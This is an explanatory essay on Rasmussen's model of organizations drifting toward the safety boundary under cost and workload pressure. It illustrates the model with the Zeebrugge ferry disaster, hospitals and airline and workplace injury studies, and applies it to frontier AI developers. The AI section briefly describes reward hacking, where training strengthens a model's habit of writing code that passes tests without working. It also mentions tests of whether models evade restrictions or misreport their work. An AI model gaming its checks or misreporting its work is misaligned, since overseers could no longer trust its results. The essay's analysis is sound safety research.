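# Migration toward the safety boundary under cost and workload pressure

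## Background: explaining accidents, and how AI models are built and released

Migration toward the safety boundary is a theory of how large accidents happen in organizations. People at work keep finding ways to save money and effort. Each saving is usually reasonable on its own, but over months or years the savings together move the whole operation toward the safety boundary, the limit beyond which nobody can recover control of the work and an accident can follow. The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen set out the theory in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), with ships, chemical plants and nuclear reactors in mind. It may also fit the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies compete hard, spend heavily and cannot yet measure the dangers of their products very well.

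### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water ran in over the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The death toll was 193 according to MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015); the formal investigation in 1987 had confirmed 188. (MAIB is the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which exists partly because of this accident.)

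The immediate cause was easy to establish. The seaman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to his post on the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed they were shut.

To find out what had made those lapses fatal, Rasmussen worked backwards from the capsizing and drew a causal tree, a diagram in which each event branches into the earlier events it depended on. Several branches meet at impaired stability, meaning the ship would tip over more easily than it should. The shipyard had added weight with extra equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the people managing passengers took on too many.

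Other branches of Rasmussen's tree concern how the ship docked. Operations managers had transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. At high tide the Zeebrugge ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew pumped water into ballast tanks to lower the bow, and the ship sailed with its bow still low. The tree also includes the managers' time pressure and standing orders, the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns. These contribute to what Rasmussen labels unsafe heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as assuming a job is done unless somebody reports otherwise.

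Almost every event in the tree is someone doing their normal work a bit more cheaply or quickly. Different departments and firms made these decisions at different times, and the danger came from how the decisions combined. A truck company's heavy lorry reduced the ship's stability. Whether that mattered depended on whether the doors were shut, which depended on a crew rota, and no one who dealt with lorries had any reason to think about rotas. An investigator working back from the wreck can easily trace all of this, but a manager at the time saw only one part of it.

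Rasmussen drew the tree knowing the outcome, and someone could probably draw much the same tree for a ferry that never sank. That is close to his point, since the Herald itself must have made many crossings with most of these conditions in place. But it also means we can't learn from a single tree how often such conditions lead to disaster.

### Three explanations of the same accident

The most familiar explanation for accidents is human error, and there was plenty of it at Zeebrugge. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) calls this the person approach, which attributes an accident to someone's forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness and tries to prevent the next one with retraining, discipline, written procedures or posters. He acknowledges that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and more convenient for managers and lawyers. According to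 Rasmussen, accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases, but he doesn't think the figure means much. Nobody follows written rules to the letter (civil servants can strike by "working according to rule"), so after any accident an investigator will find somebody who broke one. Reason adds that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistakes in different people. In aviation maintenance, reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. If that carries over to ships, sacking the seaman who slept would mostly put another tired seaman in the same position.

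A harsher explanation is that managers knew the operation was dangerous and carried on because safety cost money. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes the general form of this view, the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers under competitive pressure weigh the likely penalty for breaking a rule against the gain, and break it if the gain is bigger. This does happen. Ford executives compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a small car, with a money value for the lives that would be lost if they kept the existing design. But Vaughan argues that people assume the model far more often than they test it. She cites Grabosky, who reviewed 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She concludes that the evidence for the model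 is thin, partly because outsiders rarely get to watch people make such decisions, but she doesn't conclude that the model is false.

The migration explanation starts from the same competitive pressure but does not blame a wrongdoer. In Rasmussen's account, many people's normal efforts to be cost-effective prepare the accident over time, and then an ordinary variation in one person's behaviour sets it off. He reads the court reports on Zeebrugge this way, along with those on Bhopal (a gas leak in India), Flixborough (a chemical plant explosion in England) and Chernobyl. He also argues that if an extra precaution had removed the particular trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later. This strong claim is hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened at Zeebrugge with an alarm clock in the seaman's cabin. Researchers often use the word "drift" for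 any gradual organizational movement toward failure. Migration is one account of drift, and it attributes the movement to steady pressures to save money and effort.

Gambling and migration differ in what people knew about the risk. Captains in the company had asked for the missing indicator light, and managers ashore had turned the idea down. If the managers were gambling, they understood the request as a warning and chose the cheaper course. If this was migration, they believed that crews always shut the doors, so a light looked like money spent on a problem they didn't have. The refusal fits either explanation, and choosing between them would require knowing what the managers thought the odds were.

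After an inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, British prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven people in 1989. The trial collapsed when the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. Under the law of the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty, and the evidence against each of those people fell short. The acquittals don't prove that no one knowingly took a risk. But the earlier inquiry had found that no single person in the company was responsible for safety, which is roughly what one would expect if the risk had built up in the gaps between people's responsibilities.

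Different explanations of accidents suggest different remedies. If careless individuals cause accidents, a company should train and discipline them. If managers cause them by gambling with safety, heavier penalties should help, because a calculating manager will take them into account. Neither remedy does much about people who don't believe they are taking a risk. For them, Rasmussen recommends finding the safety boundary, making it visible to the people doing the work, and letting them practise coping near it.

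### Defence in depth, and the margin

Hazardous industries use defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that one failure alone doesn't cause an accident. *Defence in Depth*, a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes overlapping layers as the central feature of this approach. If something fails in one layer, another compensates or corrects it before anyone is harmed. Layers can be physical, like an automatic shutdown, or they can be people or procedures. The Herald had a seaman to close the doors, an officer to check him, and a hull that should have had some stability in reserve.

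Reason compares the layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage because the next slice is solid at that spot, and harm gets through only when the holes briefly line up. Some holes come from what he calls active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the hazard. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a bad design, which can sit in a system for years. Rasmussen's account has a lot in common with Reason's but puts more emphasis on defences wearing down in one direction, because cost pressure keeps pushing the same way and a breach in one barrier has no immediate visible effect.

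An organization's operating point is its current position within the range of possible ways of working, determined by such things as its staffing, spare capacity and checks. The margin is the distance from the operating point to the safety boundary. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) gives an example from a hospital with no spare beds. Surgical teams there routinely started operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting that one would become available. One day a patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse and kept the bed, and the team had to call off an operation on someone already under anaesthetic. No disaster followed, but the routine had used up the margin while appearing efficient.

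Nobody can measure the margin directly. According to Cook and Rasmussen, only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary is.

### How a frontier AI model is made and released

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and nobody writes its behaviour by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these values so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. This takes many specialised chips running for weeks or months.

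Post-training then turns the text predictor into something people can use. Staff supply examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the network's numerical values to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader rewards only what it checks, so if a program can pass the tests without really working, training can strengthen the network's tendency to write such programs along with its skill at real repairs.

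Then the company evaluates the model. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or doing AI research largely unaided. Others test the model's conduct, for example whether it gets around restrictions or gives a false account of its own work. A success shows that the model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, better tools or another hundred attempts might have worked. Testing therefore has no natural end point, and somebody has to decide when enough has been done.

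An AI company's employees often start using a model before the public does. They use it to write code and run experiments, and increasingly as an agent that carries out long, multi-step tasks with access to files, tools and the company's own computers. Risk can therefore begin before release, and checks between the company and its customers don't reduce the risk from an agent already in use inside the company.

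Developers usually release a model through an app and through a paid connection that other firms can build on. They keep the trained values, called weights, on their own machines, so they can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Some developers publish the weights instead and cannot withdraw them afterward.

A safety framework is the developer's published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Typically, if tests indicate that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have certain filters and protections against theft in place before it goes ahead. In accident research terms, the framework is a limit the company sets for itself, which it hopes leaves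 some margin before the real boundary.

### Where the savings would come from

Nearly every protective step in this process uses something the company also wants for other purposes. Chips that run evaluations, or a second model that reads an agent's logs, could instead be training the next model or serving customers. Filters use computing power on every request and turn away some people who meant no harm. Thorough testing of a finished model takes days or weeks, during which a competitor may release first. Staff also have to read transcripts, look into alerts and approve what agents ask to do, and their attention may well be the scarcest resource.

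An AI developer could save time and effort in several ways. A team could test a nearly finished version of the model so that the results are ready on launch day. It could let a program grade transcripts that people used to read. An engineer tired of approving an agent's requests one by one could give it standing permission. Each of these choices is defensible, and some might improve safety by freeing people for harder problems. But the person who sets agent permissions probably doesn't work closely with the person who schedules evaluations, and each may be relying on the other's safeguard, which could repeat the Zeebrugge pattern.

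The comparison is loose in two places. A naval architect can calculate how much water on deck will capsize a given ship, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for an AI model. And the ferry's managers did not tell the public that their ships might sink, whereas several heads of AI companies have said openly that the technology could end in catastrophe and are building it anyway. That seems to fit the gambling explanation much better than the one in which each person held only one piece of the picture. Perhaps both can apply to the same company, with leaders who accept a risk in general terms while the day-to-day work uses up safety margin that none of them is tracking. Can these companies move toward danger without anyone deciding to, and is that what is happening?

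## Rasmussen's model: three boundaries and two gradients

In Rasmussen's account, ordinary work leaves people a lot of choice, so they can move toward danger without deciding to. A job has a goal and some limits, and many ways of working will meet the goal. A ferry crew can load lorries in a different order, skip a briefing, or phone the car deck instead of walking down to it, and still reach Dover. Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space, with workers moving around inside it until they reach an edge. He drew the space as a diagram and wrote no equations for it.

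### The edges of the space and the pressures inside it

The diagram has three boundaries. An operation that crosses the boundary of economic failure loses money and eventually closes. Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, the job requires more than the staff can or will give. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen called the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance".

Managers usually create the cost gradient, a steady pressure toward cheaper and faster operation and away from economic failure. The effort gradient comes from workers, who learn by trial and error which methods take less effort. Choosing easier methods needn't mean laziness, since a nurse who saves ten minutes on paperwork probably spends them on a patient.

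Neither gradient alone would necessarily lead to an accident. A company that cared only about cost would keep cutting staff until the rest were overloaded and refused or resigned. A company in which everybody sought only to reduce their own workload would run out of money. When both pressures act, the changes that last are mostly those that save both money and effort. Dropping a safety check is an obvious candidate, because on most days the check takes money and effort and finds nothing. For example, an officer who goes up to the bridge without waiting to see the bow doors close lets the ship leave sooner and spares himself the wait.

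According to *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post about the diagram on the blog Surfing Complexity, the economic and workload boundaries generally aren't reachable because the natural pressure pushes away from them. That seems a bit strong, since companies do go bankrupt and staff do burn out. But a company close to bankruptcy can see it in its accounts and overworked people know they are tired, while someone close to the safety boundary may notice nothing unusual.

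People's methods also vary from day to day for no deep reason. A colleague is ill or a delivery comes late, and everyone adjusts. Sometimes people experiment on purpose. Rasmussen compared all this local variation to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. By itself it would go nowhere in particular. The gradients give it a direction, since people tend to keep the variations that save money or trouble and drop the others. (So the comparison is loose: a molecule doesn't remember which way was easier.)

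It isn't always clear whose position the diagram describes. In 1997 Rasmussen wrote about the behaviour of many people, each adapting to local conditions. In their 2005 paper on hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen drew a single operating point for a whole organization. A single point is much easier to think about, but it can hide a ward that is at its limit when the hospital, on average, is not.

### The boundary people believe in

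Workers who can't see the safety boundary rely on a perceived boundary, the line where they believe the limit lies or where the rules place it. In Rasmussen's diagram, the perceived boundary lies some way inside the real one, and he labelled the strip between them "error margin". Workers who go right up to the perceived boundary still have that margin left.

The strip can shrink without any change in a person's own work, because it also depends on other people's work. A captain who sails without checking the doors is fairly safe as long as someone below always shuts them. If a change in the crew's rota means the doors are no longer reliably shut, the real boundary moves toward the captain, even though he has done nothing different and hasn't heard about the change.

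The diagram shows safety campaigns as a counter-gradient, an arrow pointing away from the safety boundary. Rasmussen thought campaigns could maintain the margin, but he warned that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end" because it works only while it continues to counteract the pressures of cost and effort. He preferred to make the boundary itself visible, partly because people tend to adapt to any extra margin and use it up.

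### Why pressures and limits, and not errors

Rasmussen leaves rule-breaking out of his theory of accidents, even though somebody did break the rules at Zeebrugge, because he considers written instructions a poor standard for judging behavior. The person who writes a procedure usually thinks about one task in isolation, while the person who follows it has several tasks going at once. To turn a job into a fixed sequence of steps, the writer also has to settle every choice the job leaves open, and does so in whatever way looks rational from a desk. Even in nuclear power stations, where procedures are about as strict as they get, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying them in ways that looked quite sensible given the workload and the timing.

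Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) argue in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that investigators who find several contributing faults behind an accident are likely to class them as "resident pathogens", Reason's other name for latent conditions, even when they are normal variations in the usual practice. If an investigator would have found the same faults on a day without an accident, finding them afterward doesn't explain much.

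Rasmussen also found it very hard to pick out separate decisions in his field studies. People who know their work well don't stop to analyse a familiar situation. They choose among familiar actions by know-how, using only the information they need to tell one option from another. If two ways of loading a ship differ in speed, the loader will notice the speed but may never consider stability, because in normal conditions it doesn't help with the choice. This is probably the most important part of the theory for judging whether an organization can move toward danger without anyone deciding to. A search for the moment when somebody accepted the risk could fail simply because there wasn't one.

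Rasmussen borrowed an approach from physics. An engineer can predict how a gas will behave from the walls of its container and the pressures inside it, without following every molecule. Rasmussen proposed to describe work the same way, by its boundaries and gradients. This description can't predict who will slip or when, but he hoped it would reliably show the direction in which people will move, whoever they are. Whether case studies support this is a separate question.

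### Control from legislators down to operators

The gradients mostly start outside the workplace. Rasmussen drew the control of a hazard as a hierarchy, with the government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, the staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws become regulations, then company policy, plans and actions. Information should travel back up through logs, operational reviews, incident reports and accident analyses. *Designing System Reforms* calls this two-way flow vertical integration, and a lack of it can lead to a loss of control.

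Rasmussen illustrated the ladder with a road accident. A truck carrying oil left a narrow, snowy road, its tank ruptured, and the oil ran into a drinking-water reservoir. The immediate causes were the driver's speed and another truck that blocked the road. Higher on the ladder were the company's transport schedules, the rules about which roads dangerous loads may take, the design of the tank, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy. The people working at those higher levels were far from the truck, and most were presumably doing their jobs as usual.

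Each level faces its own pressures, such as public opinion for a government or the market for a company, and each changes at its own speed. Technology changes faster than management structures, which change faster than law. According to figures Rasmussen cites, US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Part of the problem is therefore that a rule may describe a workplace that no longer exists.

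Competition can also weaken the organisations meant to counter its effect on safety. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry, which he drew from tanker and ferry accidents, starts with the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition for scarce business neutralised the insurers and the national administrations. Shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, and neither owners nor societies kept legislators properly informed. The cost gradient, which acts on one company in the simple diagram, here acted on the company and its inspectors at the same time.

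Rasmussen and Svedung compare two weapons to explain what kind of control they think would work. A gunner firing ordinary artillery has to calculate everything beforehand, including the wind and the target's likely movement, and can't correct anything afterward. A target-seeking missile keeps observing the target and adjusts its course. Detailed rules written in advance resemble the artillery shell. Rasmussen and Svedung argue that when conditions keep changing, risk management should work more like the missile, by comparing the actual state of the operation with a stated safety goal and correcting the difference. But nobody in a shipping office can see the safety boundary the way the missile can detect its target. Rasmussen was aware of this, and wrote that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel".

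The quality of the measurements depends on the kind of accident. A company can count frequent small injuries and see whether the number is falling. After an occasional larger disaster, such as a hotel fire or train collision, investigators study what happened and improve the design. For something like a reactor meltdown, society can't wait for enough accidents to learn from, so engineers need a better model of the process than for the other two kinds. They use it to predict how an accident could happen, then check that each defence in their prediction still works.

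Rasmussen also noticed regulators moving from detailed rules to general duties, under which the law sets a goal and each company works out how to reach it. This lets people who know the work write the details, but it also makes safety one more criterion in ordinary business decisions, where it competes with cost. Governments had typically responded by requiring companies to document and disclose what they did.

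None of this rules out a manager who doesn't care about safety. Rasmussen wanted analysts to ask whether each decision-maker is committed to safety and willing to pay for it, as well as whether they have the right information and the competence to use it.

### A limit that moves

Cook and Rasmussen treated the perceived boundary less as a belief and more as a social norm. They called it the marginal boundary, the limit of what an organization treats as acceptable operation. Deliberately crossing it breaks the organization's norms. When someone drifts over it by accident, there is an immediate effort to get back inside, and staff often describe the episode as a near miss. In *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, Cook (2015) calls crossing the marginal boundary, which is common, an incident, and crossing the boundary of acceptable performance, which is rare, an accident.

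The organization sets the marginal boundary itself, so it can also move it. It usually moves the boundary inward in one step after a painful and well-publicised accident. During long quiet periods the boundary tends to creep outward. Cook and Rasmussen describe organizations "flirting with the margin", or deliberately going past the limit to see whether it was too strict. Usually nothing happens, so they set the limit a little further out and begin to work routinely in what used to be the danger zone. This test is unreliable because usually nothing would happen even if the margin were narrow, so a quiet month may reflect luck rather than a wide margin.

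In Rasmussen's 1997 model, a company could in principle migrate as far as its perceived boundary and stop there, with the error margin intact. But if that boundary moves back each time someone crosses it unharmed, the company has no natural place to stop.

An operation's risk of an accident depends on the size of its movements as well as its distance from the safety boundary. An operation can stay close to the boundary for a long time if its movements are small, and one far from it can still have an accident if it makes a large, sudden movement. Cook and Rasmussen think the organizations with the best safety records, such as airlines and nuclear power stations in the United States, have fairly fixed limits and a shared, accurate idea of where they currently are. Elsewhere, different groups have different ideas of where their organization is. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen could find little or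 no work that tried to establish where an organization's operating point was or how to make its movements smaller.

### Going solid

The term "going solid" comes from nuclear power slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, but when it fills completely with water, its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen argue that a hospital changes in a similar way when every bed is full.

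One of their cases is a chain of four patients. Staff could not move the first out of the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room was there only because intensive care had no free bed. Someone well enough for an ordinary ward was occupying an intensive-care bed, and the ward bed that person needed was occupied by a patient who was ready to leave but waiting for a relative to drive him home. A delay in his ride home could therefore delay surgery. Normally a hospital's units have enough slack to absorb each other's problems, and operating theatre staff don't need to know about such delays. This hospital stayed solid for about five weeks, during which senior managers became involved in moment-to-moment decisions about single beds.

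People adapted to the shortage in ways that kept it going. Nurses could overstate how sick their patients were to get more staff. A unit could report that a bed was still being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care a little longer to hold the bed for a colleague's planned operation. Each trick helped the people who used it but took away slack that others needed. Meanwhile, the hospital's finances may have looked better than usual, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

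Going solid makes the operating point jump rather than pushing it toward the safety boundary. A small event that would once have stayed in one ward now affects the whole hospital, and if the hospital was already close to the edge, an ordinary jump can carry it over. This brings Cook and Rasmussen nearer to the safety researcher David Woods, whose ideas Surfing Complexity compares with Rasmussen's. Woods starts from an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights within which it flies properly. He argues that pressure to be faster and cheaper makes a system brittle, so that it performs badly near any of its limits. Savings can probably cause both problems, since a hospital that closes spare beds moves closer to the edge and also loses the slack that kept its movements small.

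### An illustration with numbers

The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a real company. The formulas are the standard ones for Brownian motion with drift, which is movement at a steady average rate with random variation.

Let M be the margin, v the net movement toward the safety boundary each month, and s the standard deviation of one month's movement. The average time until the operation crosses the boundary is M/v, and the variance of that time is M·s²/v³. With a margin of 10 units, a net movement of 0.5 a month and a standard deviation of 1, the average is 20 months and the standard deviation of the crossing time is about 9. The operation is certain to cross eventually, but the timing is quite unpredictable. About one operation in six would cross within the first year, and about one in seventeen would still not have crossed after three years.

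Now suppose a safety campaign pushes the operation away from the boundary at 0.6 a month, while the original pressure still pushes toward it at 0.5, for a net movement of 0.1 a month away. The chance of ever crossing is then exp(−2·0.1·M/s²) = exp(−2), or about 14%. Crossing is still possible because a run of bad months can come early, before the campaign has moved the operation far enough away. If the campaign had started when only half the margin was left, the chance would be about 37%.

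| Net movement per month | Random variation | Chance of ever crossing | Time to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 toward | 1 | certain | average 20 months, standard deviation 9 |
| 0.25 toward | 1 | certain | average 40 months, standard deviation 25 |
| 0.5 toward | 2 | certain | average 20 months, standard deviation 18 |
| none | 1 | certain | half cross within about 18 years; no finite average |
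| 0.1 away | 1 | 14% | |
| 0.1 away | 2 | 61% | |

When the pressures exactly balance, an operation that moves at random will still eventually cross the boundary, though it can take a very long time. In the last two rows, the campaign is equally strong, but doubling the size of the random movements raises the chance of crossing from 14% to 61%. Going solid could have this effect on an organization even if its safety effort hasn't weakened.

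The calculation also shows why a campaign has to continue. If one exactly cancels the pressure for a year and then ends, the average time to crossing rises from 20 months to about 32, a delay roughly as long as the campaign. Afterward the company moves toward the boundary as fast as before.

These results rest on convenient assumptions that are mostly false. The model treats safety as a single distance, in units that nobody can define. It keeps the pressure, the amount of variation and the safety boundary constant for years, and it treats the variation as independent from month to month. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody in the imaginary company notices anything. Real people pull back after a scare, which would lengthen the times, and relax after a quiet spell, which would shorten them.

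### Simulations in which people react

Morrison and Wears (2017) built a computer simulation of those reactions in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, later published in *Cognition, Technology & Work*. They used system dynamics, which represents an organization as a set of quantities that feed back on one another. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*. The operating point moves along a single scale, where higher means safer. Morrison and Wears merged the economic and workload boundaries into one efficiency boundary at the top, and put the marginal and safety boundaries at the bottom. Efficiency pressure pushes the point down and safety pressure pushes it up. The organization occasionally makes an excursion, a temporary dip toward danger.

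Two of the feedback loops reduce safety. When an excursion crosses the marginal boundary and no accident follows, the marginal boundary moves down. The operating point is then further from the level that causes alarm, so safety pressure weakens and the next excursion can go deeper. The efficiency boundary also moves down with experience. A company that has spent less for a while comes to treat that spending as normal, so it feels the same cost pressure again at a lower level of safety. This second loop isn't in Rasmussen's diagram, and it suggests that reaching a cost target might not relieve the pressure for long.

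Morrison and Wears found that their simulated organization behaved as Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, including the drift into flirting with the margin. The simulation is a useful check that his account is logically consistent, since a verbal description can hide a step that doesn't follow. It isn't evidence that real organizations behave this way, because Morrison and Wears built his account into the equations.

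Nizar and colleagues extended the simulation to shipping companies, where managers ashore and crews at sea often understand the situation differently. They again separated workload from cost. When cost pressure raises the crew's workload beyond what people can manage, the crew look for shortcuts, which deepen the excursions. In one scenario, the managers didn't know about the shortcuts and based their safety effort on the part of the excursions they could see. In the other, they knew the full extent. The team ran each scenario 100 times for each of four periods.

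| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers unaware | Average accidents, managers informed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Informed managers had 35% fewer accidents over one year and 41–42% fewer over the longer periods. The simulation more or less built in the direction of that result, because its managers push back against problems they see. The more interesting result is that the informed companies still had so many accidents. Knowing about the shortcuts reduced the danger but left the cost and workload pressures in place.

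In the table, the simulated companies in the unaware scenario average 0.4 accidents in the first year and about 0.9 a year after that, whichever periods one compares. They seem to start at a comfortable distance from the boundary, lose that margin in about a year, and then stay near the boundary rather than getting steadily worse. How long this would take in a real company is unknown, because Nizar and colleagues chose the values on theoretical grounds, without data from real ships. They say future studies should use actual data.

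Those measurements may be harder to get for software than for ships. According to *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026), many of the useful signals in software operations are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort. Shares must add up to 100%, so when one rises another must fall, even if nothing has become more dangerous. Standard anomaly detection methods can therefore mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. Software also changes its structure so often that a monitoring scheme can be out of date before the rare event it was designed to detect occurs.

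## Evidence that cost and workload pressure erode safety margins

The simulated shipping companies lost their margin because researchers had programmed them to respond to pressure that way. To find out whether real companies do the same, economists have compared accident and injury records with company accounts, and safety researchers have watched people at work or asked them which rules they skip. Nobody can observe the margin directly, so most of these studies count the harm that should become more common as it shrinks.

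### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are convenient to study because US authorities log their accidents in detail and even privately owned airlines have to disclose their finances. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the operating margins of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents per departure the following year, controlling for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the difficulty of flying in Alaska. She estimated that an airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would have about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

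The effect is small, and the basic estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That counts against the most obvious alternative explanation, that some airlines have good managers who keep both profits and safety high. Other explanations remain possible. For example, an airline might have changed its fleet in the same years that its profits fell.

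The link was strongest among small airlines. For the largest, Rose found no clear effect on accidents. In separate data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, large airlines reported more when their profits were higher. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut costs. The incident data are hard to interpret, because an airline that takes safety seriously may simply report more.

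Rose's results fit poorly with any theory in which operations steadily move toward danger. In one version of her model, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year across the three decades, and she found no rise after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes and airlines began to compete much harder. Better aircraft and air traffic control probably explain a lot of the fall. The airlines may have used up some of the extra margin from the new technology, but clearly not all of it.

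However, the management researcher Peter Madsen found that among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, accident risk was highest for those very close to their profit goals, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its goal. The pattern was the same for 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, and for 5,829 lesser incidents.

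Rose's results imply that an airline doing very badly financially should be among the more dangerous ones, while Madsen's imply that it should be among the safer. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured performance. Madsen compared each airline with its own recent past, so one that loses money every year could still be meeting its target. He doubts that anyone consciously cuts safety spending to reach a goal, and thinks people close to a goal take risks without realising it. This is very similar to Rasmussen's view, although records of profits and accidents can't be used to tell what anybody was thinking.

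Other airline studies are mixed. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability and growth in the share of seats filled affect accidents, but no effect when it tests profitability alone. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, used monthly data for the whole US industry and found a worse safety record when fuel prices, short-term interest rates or stock market volatility rose. To test whether managers' decisions or staff stress explained the link, he used health and safety violations as a measure of the first and employees' online reviews of their employers as a measure of the second. Managers' decisions fitted better. Both measures are crude, though, and staff exhaustion can cause safety violations as easily as managers' budget decisions can.

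INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study that points the other way. After an accident that destroyed an aircraft, airlines with good safety records increased their sales of aircraft by 55% if they were less profitable and by 29% if they were more profitable. The less profitable airlines were also more likely to buy models they considered more reliable. The researchers point out that senior managers make fleet decisions and know what another crash would mean for the company. These managers may even suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made flying less safe. If so, a struggling airline could spend heavily on its fleet, where safety decisions are highly visible, while saving on many smaller safety decisions that get little attention.

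### Debt, forecasts and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are much more common than serious airline accidents, which are so rare that even thirty years of data leave a lot of uncertainty. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records for about 25,000 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work. Injuries were not associated with the company's debt in later years, so the injuries seem unlikely to have caused the debt.

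Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Even the result for debt doesn't establish cause and effect, because companies choose how much to borrow.

They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three, and for each one compared workplaces whose owners were affected with similar workplaces whose owners weren't.

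| Event | Companies affected | Injuries, for a change in cash flow of one standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Less certain after matching workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more | The two groups differed in industry and in earlier injury trends |
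| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers had more cash for their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

None of these events is conclusive evidence, as Cohn and Wardlaw admit. But each has a different weakness, and it would be quite a coincidence if three separate flaws all produced the same answer. An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had *fewer* safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that violations aren't injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule an inspector would notice.

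Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) examines the pressure on US companies to meet stock market analysts' earnings forecasts each quarter. Missing a forecast by even a cent can send the share price down sharply, so companies that only just meet it are the most likely to have squeezed their operations to get there. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the study covered 868 companies, with injury records from 2002 to 2011. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees where the owner had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, compared with 3.69 for all the others. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference in injury rates at roughly 12%.

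Companies were not randomly assigned to just meet a forecast, so this is a correlation. It matches the pattern Madsen found for airlines, with the most harm near the target and less on either side, but in different industries and for a different kind of harm. Among later studies listed by UCLA Anderson Review, one found injury rates 10% higher when short sellers (investors betting that a share price will fall) were targeting a company. Another found that safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought companies and took them off the stock market. The private equity result fits the idea that pressure to meet forecasts harms safety, although a buyer who plans to resell a company also has a good reason to want a clean record. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that when a company breaks a condition of its loan and its lenders gain a say in running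 it, the lenders push for cost cuts and workplace safety gets worse.

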